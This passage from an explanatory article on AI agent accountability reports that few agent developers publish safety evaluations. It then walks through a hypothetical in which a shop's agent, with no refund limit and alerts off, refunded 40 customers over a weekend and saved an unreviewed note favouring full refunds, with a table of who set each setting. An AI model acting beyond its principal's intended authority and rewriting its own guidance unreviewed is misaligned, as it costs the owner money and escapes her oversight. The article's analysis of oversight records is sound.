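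Information about safety was scarcer. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. The project's website, the AI Agent Index, lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Testing the underlying model isn't a good substitute, because it doesn't cover the tools and permissions added to it.

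The researchers didn't test the agents, and a blank entry means only that they found nothing public. An outsider can't tell a company that keeps excellent records but doesn't publish them from one that keeps none, which is a problem for a small shop choosing a supplier.

### The record for the $5,000 weekend

When the shop's agent refunded 40 customers, its log showed the payments but not who had left the refund limit blank. The following record would have taken the supplier's software very little space to keep:

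| When | Setting | Who set it | Who else could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Model: the developer's March version | Supplier | Nobody at the shop |
| Thursday, 3.15 p.m. | Person responsible: the shop's owner | Owner | Nobody |
| Thursday, 3.20 p.m. | Instruction: "keep customers happy" | Owner | Assistant manager |
| Thursday, 3.25 p.m. | Refund policy: January version, with no rule for late parcels | Owner | Assistant manager |
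| Thursday, 3.40 p.m. | Refund tool: on, through the agent's own account | Owner | Supplier |
| Thursday, 3.40 p.m. | Maximum refund: blank, meaning no limit | Supplier's default, which the owner saw and left | Supplier |
| Thursday, 3.40 p.m. | Approval and alerts: off | Supplier's default, on a page the owner didn't open | Supplier |
| Saturday, 9.12 a.m. | Saved note: full refunds resolve delivery complaints | The agent, after the first refund, with no review | Owner |
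| Monday, 8.50 a.m. | Refund tool: off | Owner | Assistant manager |

The rows about defaults are the most important. Ordinary software often records only what people change, so a setting that everybody ignored leaves no trace. This record shows both parties that the supplier chose to have no limit and that the owner was shown the field. It also shows that approvals and alerts were off by default on a page she never opened. She is still accountable for connecting the agent to her money, but the supplier has more to explain about those two settings than about the limit.

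The record can't show why the model made the first refund. It also can't show whether the owner left the limit blank because she trusted the agent or because a phone call interrupted her.

The supplier could remove some of that doubt by keeping the refund tool off until she typed either an amount or "no limit". She might still type the first number she thought of, but she would know she had set a limit, and the limit would be on record.

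The shop has a reason not to want such a record. If the tracking website's owner sued it, the row about alerts would help her show that nobody at the shop would have known what the agent was doing that weekend. A record helps a careful company prove that it was careful, but a careless one may be better off without it, unless a court or regulator treats the missing record as evidence against the company.
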